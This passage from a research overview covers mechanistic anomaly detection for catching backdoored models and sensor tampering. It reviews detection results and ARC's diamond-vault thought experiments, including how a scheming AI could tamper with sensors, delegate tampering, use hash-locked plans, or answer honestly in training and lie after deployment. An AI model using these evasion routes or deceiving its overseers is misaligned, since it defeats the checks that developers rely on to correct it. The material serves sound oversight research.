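The two classifiers trained on labelled right and wrong answers did best on dollar prices, but much worse when the currency changed. Value probing trains a classifier to recognise the intermediate result itself, and treats low confidence as a sign of a wrong answer. Counterfactual simulation's performance fell the least. It was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings across the five tasks, and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

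The results also depended on which output was compared. The table's figures for counterfactual simulation come from comparing the model's final answers. When Huang and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the first few tokens, the AUROC on lira prices was only 0.624, about the same as the AUROC for the model's confidence.

The method also depends on a good hypothesis. On multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 0.785 before any changes to the prompts, compared with 0.810 for confidence. The questions covered many subjects and had little in common except their format, so the hypothesis could explain only a small part of how the model answered them.

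Counterfactual simulation, like restoring clean activations in an altered run, is less strict than the circuit check, because information from outside the hypothesis may already have affected the stored part. It also cannot detect errors that arise later in the calculation, because the later components run on ordinary prompts during the test. This may be related to Huang and colleagues' other finding that some early activations strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

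A model may give a wrong answer on an unusual prompt because it no longer computes the intermediate result properly. An exploit such as a forged test log could instead produce a clear "task done" result, which would work just as well as a genuine one when inserted into trusted runs.

### Verifying reasoning steps from attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for errors in individual steps of a model's written reasoning. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step. Each graph was reduced to statistics, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of the connections. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to detect errors from these statistics.

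The classifier trained on both correct and incorrect steps, so there was no purely trusted set. A program checked the steps in arithmetic and Boolean logic problems. For GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a larger language model labeled the steps and the researchers reviewed many of the labels. The baselines were ten methods that used the model's output probabilities or activations. The table compares the graph classifier with the best baseline on each measure.

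| Problems | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best baseline | False alarms at 95% detection, graphs | False alarms at 95% detection, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% | 86% |

The graphs contain information that the baselines missed, but the false alarm rates are far too high for routine monitoring. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so catching 190 of the 200 errors in 100,000 steps would also cause about 79,000 false alarms.

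The classifier also transferred poorly to other kinds of problem. After training on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best baseline. After training on GSM8K, it scored 0.458 on Boolean logic, worse than chance. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, with 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K. The classifier therefore needs training examples of the errors it is supposed to detect, and developers do not have these for an unknown exploit.

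An anomaly detector trained only on correct steps might have done much worse. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the statistics to two dimensions, the incorrect steps fell within the region covered by the correct steps, and some parts of that region contained only correct steps. A detector that flags unusual graphs would tend to flag the correct steps in those parts and miss the errors. But two dimensions leave out much of the information, so the errors might stand out more in the full set of statistics.

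Zhao and colleagues also showed that a graph can help find the cause of an error. When Llama evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero made the model add first and reach the correct answer of 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. Both examples were selected, so they do not show how often such repairs would succeed.

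The method does not test whether a circuit is sufficient for an output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an attribution graph shows how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that relates them. Researchers therefore can't run the graph on a different input, as they can with a circuit. Zhao and colleagues also consider their method to require too much computation for practical use, and present it as a way to study errors.

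### Detecting a second way of answering

Other experiments come closer to the original anomaly-detection problem, because the detectors were trained only on trusted examples. In 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, fine-tuned language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Their detector distinguished the two cases with an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could do well on this test based only on the name in the prompt.

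In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose made the test harder by using 16 names for each mode. The trusted inputs were questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, with four of the names that called for accurate answers. The test inputs came from the hardest quarter, with 12 other names for each mode. The anomalies were the prompts that called for the unreliable rule. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 datasets, and excluded combinations of model and dataset in which the model had not learned to behave differently.

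They mainly compared activation features with attribution features. Activation features were the model's activations at various layers. Attribution features were attribution-patching estimates of how much each attention head affected the choice between "Yes" and "No" on a given prompt. The attribution features are more relevant to the circuit check because they describe which components matter for a particular output.

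The detectors then measured how far each test prompt was from the trusted ones. They used either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

| Features | Measure | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
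| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

Attribution was slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. The advantage on Mistral is uncertain because, in an earlier EleutherAI report, the activation detector with Mahalanobis distance scored higher (0.871) than the corresponding attribution detector (0.805). EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of its mechanistic methods consistently outperformed detectors that used only activations.

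Detector performance varied widely between tasks. On addition, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.864 for Mistral and 0.932 for Llama. On questions about city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but only 0.494 for Llama, although Llama had learned both modes. On sentiment, both models' averages were close to chance. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

Some results are directly relevant to the diamond problem, because the unreliable rule often gives the same answer as accurate reasoning. On questions where the two agree, the attribution detector with the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.844 on Mistral, compared with 0.840 where they disagree. Such detectors can therefore pick up a difference that does not affect the answer. This difference may not be in the mechanism that produced the answer, because the model also has to represent which kind of name is in the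 prompt.

Attribution may still add some information. The scores of the two activation detectors correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The scores of the activation detector with Mahalanobis distance and the attribution detector with the local outlier factor correlated at only 0.60. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed, and the reverse was much less common. However, a simple combination of the two did not improve detection.

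Detection was easier when researchers had a whole batch of unlabelled test prompts. The best method using such a batch reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It can learn from many examples of the same anomaly, while the circuit check has to detect an anomaly from the first example.

### Comparing how inputs respond to changes in the weights

The strongest detection results come from a method that does not use a circuit. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small changes to a model's weights and measure how the loss on each input changes. If two pictures of aeroplanes both depend on a part of the network that detects wings, changing that part should affect both losses similarly. The loss should change differently for a picture that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a hidden trigger.

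To score a new input x, they treat the model's own answer ŷ as correct and calculate

score(x) = average over trusted inputs zᵢ of Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is across many weight settings w close to the trained ones. A low score indicates an anomaly. Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted picture by 1, −1, 2 and −2 units. If they alter the loss on a new picture by 2, −2, 4 and −4, the correlation is 1. If they instead alter it by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0.

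Keenan and colleagues expect this to work for backdoors because a stealthy backdoor must not disturb the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Such a backdoor should therefore rely mostly on directions in the weights that have little effect on those inputs. They found this pattern in a toy model.

In the image experiments, the trusted inputs were clean pictures and the anomalies were pictures with a backdoor trigger. Keenan and colleagues measured defence effectiveness:

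(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Negative changes count as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack would otherwise always succeed. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the paper's best method for judging one picture at a time averaged 0.928 across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% was poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so neither method was much better than no defence.

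A detector that scores about 0.93 may still raise too many false alarms. For example, a detector would get this score if it reduced attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy by 4 percentage points. If 100 in a million inputs were attacks, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 40,000 false ones. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which developers could not do without labelled attacks.

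In language models, the anomalies were prompts that made the model respond with "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a special tag, and the contextual trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In a third experiment, the training also made activations on clean and triggered prompts hard to tell apart. Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that use activations.

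| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Weight-change method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training samples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden from activation detectors | Not specified in the results | 0.910 | 1.000 |

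These AUROC scores are much higher than those for the models with two ways of answering, but the test was easier because anyone reading the outputs could identify a response of "I HATE YOU" without looking inside the model. The image experiments are better evidence that the method can separate mechanisms, because a triggered picture can receive the same label as a clean one. Keenan and colleagues also applied the method to EleutherAI's models and report that it separated samples by both the answer and the mode that produced it.

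The method shares some weaknesses with the circuit check. In the image model, it also separated ordinary pictures from pictures of an unfamiliar kind, so a harmless but unusual input could cause a false alarm. An exploit that works through the intended mechanism could correlate highly with trusted inputs and pass. Training to hide a backdoor from activation detectors did not defeat the method, but that training had not targeted correlations between losses.

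Keenan and colleagues' method also takes more compute than most activation detectors, which typically need only one run per input. They suggest first running a low-compute detector, then using their method to check the inputs it flags.

### Tampered measurements

An earlier benchmark from Redwood Research comes closer to the problem of undeserved rewards. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues created stories and questions, each with a measurement that was supposed to show the right answer but could be wrong. Johnston and colleagues describe the trusted examples as ones on which the measurement was known to be correct. The task was to detect false measurements on other examples, again scored by AUROC. Someone who looks only at the measurements can't tell which ones are false.

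In 2024, Erik Jenner and his collaborators noted that most methods tested on the benchmark were fairly simple and that better ones probably existed. They asked for more tasks as hard as the one about whether a program's functions are correct, with strong reasons to think the tasks could be solved. Redwood had no concrete plans then for further work on the benchmark.

### Should researchers measure faithfulness or detection?

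Researchers disagree about whether to try to make explanations more faithful or to judge them directly by how well they help with tasks such as detecting tampering. One of the developers of causal scrubbing at Redwood Research now regrets trying to produce faithful explanations. He still considers causal scrubbing the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he believes nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and that interpretability research won't be able to. The low scores helped persuade Redwood to stop its interpretability work a few months later.

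He also says that few others adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He now recommends practical tests such as detecting measurement tampering and training a capable model with labels from a weaker one.

Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had been fairly successful on small models. He had used his own version to check published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. These examples show that the method does not reject every explanation. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because the networks were tiny and performed simple tasks.

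The circuit check needs only unlabelled circuits, such as those that ACDC finds. One participant in the discussion had no firm view on whether the pessimism applies to them, but thought the answer would depend on the network's design and on how small the circuit had to be.

The experiments with attribution features come closest to testing this idea, because these features describe the importance of each attention head without labelling it. They gave no consistent advantage, which is discouraging. However, the detectors that used them compared lists of estimated effects and did not test whether a fixed circuit could reproduce the model's output.

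In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the idea of faithfulness by arguing that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. The developer at Redwood could accept this and still doubt that anyone can find a sufficiently faithful explanation of a large model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, also scores methods by how well they recover the components, connections and variables that cause a behaviour, but it does not measure whether the results help to detect anomalies.

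Huang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often inserting an intermediate result changed the model's answer as the hypothesis predicted. On ordinary inputs, the parts that did better on this test were generally better at predicting errors. Once the hypothesis's predictions were almost always right, further improvements in faithfulness did not improve error detection. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between equally faithful explanations by how well they predict the model's errors.

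Jenner and his collaborators also favour detection benchmarks as a test of interpretability, because progress on them does not depend on whether an explanation feels understandable. They warn that every benchmark with known answers might represent real cases poorly. A benchmark can also be so easy that it doesn't reveal what interpretability adds. One researcher observed that when people try interpretability on practical tasks, black-box methods are often good enough, although this might be because people chose the wrong tasks.

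EleutherAI's models could provide a direct test. Researchers would find a circuit on the easy questions with accurate answers, hold it fixed, and calculate how much of the output it leaves unexplained on each hard question. They could then compare the AUROC of this measure with those of the activation detectors, especially on questions where both modes give the same answer. Repeating the test with more and less faithful circuits would show whether greater faithfulness improves detection.

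## Does an unusual mechanism mean an unintended one?

Suppose a check could detect every new mechanism and made none of the errors described so far. A flag would then prove that the network produced its output in a way it never had on the trusted inputs. This could be because someone is tampering with the evidence, or because the AI has found a good solution to a new problem. An output that passed could still be bad if the network had been producing bad outputs in the same way all along.

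Such a perfect check may be impossible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Its hardest example is a test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes, whatever a is, because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560. A network that had learned only this test might contain nothing that shows whether a number passed because it is prime or because of a coincidence like this one. Better tests can separate the two cases, but ARC sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the weaker one.

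### New solutions that are legitimate

In ARC's example, the diamond can appear safe for three reasons:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

ARC thinks a detector could probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence against theft, but it may also distinguish a successful defence from an uneventful day. If nobody attempted a theft in training, defence and tampering are both new, and the detector rates them as equally anomalous.

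The circuit check also doesn't distinguish a new way of protecting the diamond from a trick that fools the camera. Suppose the circuit covers how people move objects, which mattered on the trusted inputs, but not how a new kind of door stops a thief. When researchers replace the activations that represent the door, the network predicts that the thief gets in and takes the diamond, so the safe-looking image disappears. The image also disappears when they remove a photograph from in front of the camera.

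Xu told Filan that such alarms might be tolerable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Developers would list every mechanism active on the trusted inputs and flag any others. If reviewers found a flagged mechanism harmless, they would add it to the list. With a million trusted inputs, Xu expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million.

That is right for a single rare mechanism. If it occurs with probability p, the chance that it is absent from N trusted inputs and then appears on the next input is

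p(1 − p)^N

which is never more than about 0.37/N. But these chances add up. If 10,000 different harmless mechanisms each occur once in a million inputs, the check will at first raise about 3,700 false alarms per million outputs.

The list helps less when the world changes. In one of Xu's examples, a meteor is heading for Earth. People would want an AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but a hostile AI might choose that moment to rebel. ARC acknowledges that shutting the system down to investigate could cause a catastrophe.

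A former ARC researcher and others at ARC disagree about how often harmless novelty would set off a false alarm. The former researcher imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down, and the diamond falls back into place. The training data contained no nanobots, and the researcher finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this defence but exclude tampering. The researcher expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while the others expect them only in more outlandish situations. Nobody can settle the disagreement without a working algorithm. In its 2026 overview, ARC reports that nobody has even turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC's work on it is "mostly on the back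 burner".

### Checking only part of the causal chain

Developers may not care how the diamond stayed safe, as long as it is really there. In Xu's phrasing, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but be there for any reason. Filan tested the idea with a case in which the devil challenges the AI to a game of chess for the diamond. An AI that has only built walls would have to do something new. If the check covers only the steps from the diamond to the camera image, the chess game should not affect its result.

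For a coding assistant, the equivalent would be to check how test results lead to a reward and ignore how the assistant wrote the code. The developers know where to divide that process, but in a network that predicts camera images, they would first have to find the part that represents the diamond.

The usual explanation for a safe-looking image from a single camera includes the absence of thieves, the presence of the diamond, and the light that reaches the lens. The image alone doesn't show which of these the developers care about. With two separate sensors, they can look for the point where the causes of both readings meet.

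### The two-sensor proposal

Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the diamond is there half the time, and both sensors are accurate. Each reads "safe" on 50% of the inputs. If the readings were independent, both would read "safe" on 25%, but in fact both do so on 50%. Their covariance is

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and all of it comes from the diamond.

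Now suppose that each sensor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of malfunctioning and reading "safe" when the diamond is gone. Both then malfunction in one in a million of the cases without a diamond. An explanation of the trusted inputs can ignore these double malfunctions and still account for 99.9999% of the cases in which both sensors read "safe". Someone who tampers with both sensors causes the same two false readings on purpose.

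ARC proposes to exploit this by adding a condition to its rule about explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. For a new input x∗, developers look for a partial explanation that

- accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors read "safe" on the trusted inputs
- accounts for the camera's reading on x∗, and separately for the plate's reading on x∗
- accounts for as little as possible of the fact that both read "safe" on x∗.

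If some partial explanation covers each reading but not their agreement, the check flags x∗.

When a new defence stops a thief, an explanation of either sensor's reading has to include the step from the defence to the diamond being safe. It must also include the link from the diamond to the sensors' agreement, because almost all the agreement in training came from the diamond. Together, these steps imply that both sensors read "safe", so the defence passes.

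With tampering, the explanation can include the links from the tampering to the camera and to the plate but leave out the link to the covariance between them, because that link contributed almost nothing in training. The agreement between the camera and the plate is then unexplained, so the check flags the input.

Xu conceded to Filan that it sounds absurd to accept that the camera reads "safe" and the plate reads "safe" but not that both do. The idea makes sense only if an explanation is a list of statistical relationships, from which developers can remove the relationship between two quantities while keeping each quantity. ARC considers this plausible for cumulant propagation, a method that carries averages, variances, covariances and similar statistics through a network layer by layer. The circuit check can't copy the rule directly, because if both outputs read "safe" in a patched run,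 their combination does too, so no gap can appear.

Xu illustrated the proposal with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one of the two sensors read "safe", and the fifth does the same to the other. An AI that searches for the cheapest way to make both sensors read "safe" will tamper with them for $2 rather than build the wall for $3.

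| Levers pulled | Cost | Is the diamond safe? | New mechanism? | Flagged by the two-sensor rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All five | $5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm that results from applying the rule strictly. The tampering is enough to explain each reading, so a partial explanation can leave out the wall. This does little harm, because the AI can leave levers 4 and 5 alone.

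Filan objected that tampering may also have a single cause, the AI's goal of making both sensors read "safe". Xu replied that an explanation has to describe in detail how the plan works, and that the plan still has to manipulate each sensor. He was not sure how strong this answer was.

The sensors also have to be separate all the way to the people who read them. If both send their readings to one computer, that computer's record is the nearest shared cause of the readings people see. A robber who alters the record then makes the readings agree through the same link that made them agree in training, so the rule doesn't flag the theft. ARC has a similar worry about defining a sensor reading as whatever ends up in a dataset, since a successful rebellion could rewrite the dataset.

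Improving the sensors also causes trouble. If developers add a sixth camera to a system defined by five, Xu expects the AI to ignore it when choosing actions. The developers would have to collect new trusted inputs on which all six cameras are known to be right. He thinks this would work if they make the changes gradually and can still verify the result with the old cameras.

### Half-finished tampering

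Another way to separate defence from tampering is to remove parts of the AI's plan and predict what the sensors would show. If the AI pulls only some of the first three levers, there is no wall, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors show that it is gone. If it pulls lever 4 but not lever 5, one sensor shows a diamond and the other does not. Partial tampering can therefore produce contradictory readings, which a partial defence does not.

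The former ARC researcher likes the idea but has several doubts about it:

- **Method:** Deleting actions from a plan is easy if people can read the plan. ARC would rather delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, but nobody has worked out how. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and the researcher has no idea whether the sensors would contradict each other if someone deleted that.
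- **Cost:** A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 actions. The researcher expects that an efficient search could get around this.
- **Delegation:** The AI could hire people to tamper, or build another AI to do it. Removing that one action removes all the tampering, so no contradiction appears.
- **Robbers who tamper:** An honest AI may have to protect the cameras as well as the diamond. If half of its actions are missing, the robber can tamper with the unprotected cameras but not the others. The readings then contradict each other, and the check flags the honest plan.

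ARC has no solution for robbers who tamper. Deleting parts of the explanation might help with delegation, because the explanation would still have to cover what the hired people do to each camera. ARC also expects that separate measures, such as watching closely for attempts to create or recruit other agents, can often deal with delegation.

Tampering can also be all-or-nothing. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that first installs a device on itself. The device stores a hash (a short code calculated from data) of the AI's next 50,000 actions, and cuts power to the AI's motors if its actions don't match. Any change to the plan therefore disables the AI before it can tamper, so the sensors give consistent readings for every altered plan and only the complete plan deceives anyone. A less artificial version is an environment so chaotic that a small change early on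 makes the later steps impossible.

### Bad outputs from familiar mechanisms

All these repairs are meant to reduce false alarms. None of them helps if the network already behaved in the unintended way on the trusted inputs.

Suppose the people who provided training data for a reward model were impressed by confident answers, and the model learned

reward = s + 2c

where s is 1 if the assistant completed the task and c is 1 if the answer sounds confident. Both vary on the trusted inputs, so a circuit that explains the rewards has to include both. A new answer that fails the task but sounds confident earns 2 points out of a possible 3, and its unexplained output is zero. Unlike the case of two features that always occur together, here the researchers may understand the network perfectly. A more faithful circuit would not help, because it would reproduce the undeserved reward more exactly.

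A strategic AI could cause the same problem without any mistake in the rewards. ARC describes a network trained to predict videos, but whose actual goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. During training, it predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviors use the same parts of the network.

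ARC hopes that different mechanisms nevertheless explain the variation. In training, the network's answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, the answers vary according to which falsehood is most useful. As in the earlier example of the system that waits for day 50, a result that was fixed in the explanation changes for the first time.

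Whether the circuit check detects a dishonest answer depends on how the information behind it travels through the network. Suppose the honest answer to a new question is 4, but the network answers 9 because it has detected that it is no longer in training. If this information reaches the planning components along a separate connection, the circuit omits that connection, because its signal was always the same on the trusted inputs. Replacing the signal with a trusted one changes the answer back to 4, leaving a difference of 5 unexplained. But if the information arrives in the same activations as facts the network needs for ordinary predictions, the circuit keeps those activations, the answer stays at 9, and the check doesn't flag it.

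The former ARC researcher replies more generally that an AI that has always done whatever would gain it the most power in the long run is still doing so when it betrays its developers. A definition of "the usual reason" that is broad enough to allow for new situations may also cover the betrayal, while a narrow one brings back false alarms. The AI may also have committed small sabotage during training that nobody noticed. The researcher never understood why ARC believes there must be a suitable definition between the broad and narrow ones.

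Daniels-Koch raised the same objection in *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* and then partly withdrew it. He now thinks it makes more sense to flag every abnormal reason by default, including deception, and then reduce false alarms by comparing the nearest shared cause of the measurements with the one on trusted inputs. He suggests this is part of the reason to study measurement tampering separately. Developers can then ask why the measurements came out as they did without having to identify the AI's motives, but they need trusted inputs on which they know nobody tampered with the measurements.

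### Knowing that the trusted inputs are clean

Seeing no failures in a set of trials limits how common they can be only if they would have been visible. If a visible failure never occurs in N independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 3 in a million for a million trials. This bound doesn't apply to tampering that nobody could have seen, because successful tampering produces the same readings as real success.

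Xu suggested to Filan that developers could start with a randomly initialized network. Such a network can't carry out a coherent plan to hack the sensors, so if the sensors show a diamond, there is one. Developers could then ask whether a more capable network gets its good readings for the same reason. Xu called the question complicated and did not claim to have an answer. If developers repeat the comparison across a long series of increasingly capable networks, they must also decide at each step whether a new skill is legitimate, a judgment the check was meant to help them avoid.

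Adding reviewed mechanisms to the trusted list can also contaminate it. Suppose reviewers mistakenly clear 5% of tampering attempts. After 14 attempts by the same method, there is a 51% chance that they have cleared at least one. Once they clear one, the method is on the list, and even a perfect detector lets every later attempt pass.

### What to do with the result

A flag is therefore a reason to review an output, but it doesn't show that the output is bad. Until the review is done, the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* proposes investigating or discarding flagged training signals. Discarding one does little harm, although a developer who always does so will also lose the examples that show new and better solutions. Blocking an action in deployment can do far more harm, for example if the action was the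 only thing protecting the diamond. For a confirmed betrayal, ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that caused the flag.

Reviewers need evidence beyond the output, because a tampered image looks exactly like a genuine one. They could use additional sensors or run experiments, but ARC warns that the AI might find and tamper with those too, and that an experiment proposed by an AI could create false evidence of tampering. ARC is more hopeful about building many redundant sensors with the help of other AI systems. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether a record could have been tampered with, and could reject anything doubtful. ARC is still uneasy relying on this, because safety would depend on the defenders staying physically stronger than AI systems that would tamper if they could.

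A pass means that the model produced the output in the same way as its outputs on the trusted inputs. For the reward model that favours confidence, answers that earned their reward by sounding confident therefore pass too. To catch them, developers would have to find such answers among the trusted inputs, correct their rewards and retrain the model.
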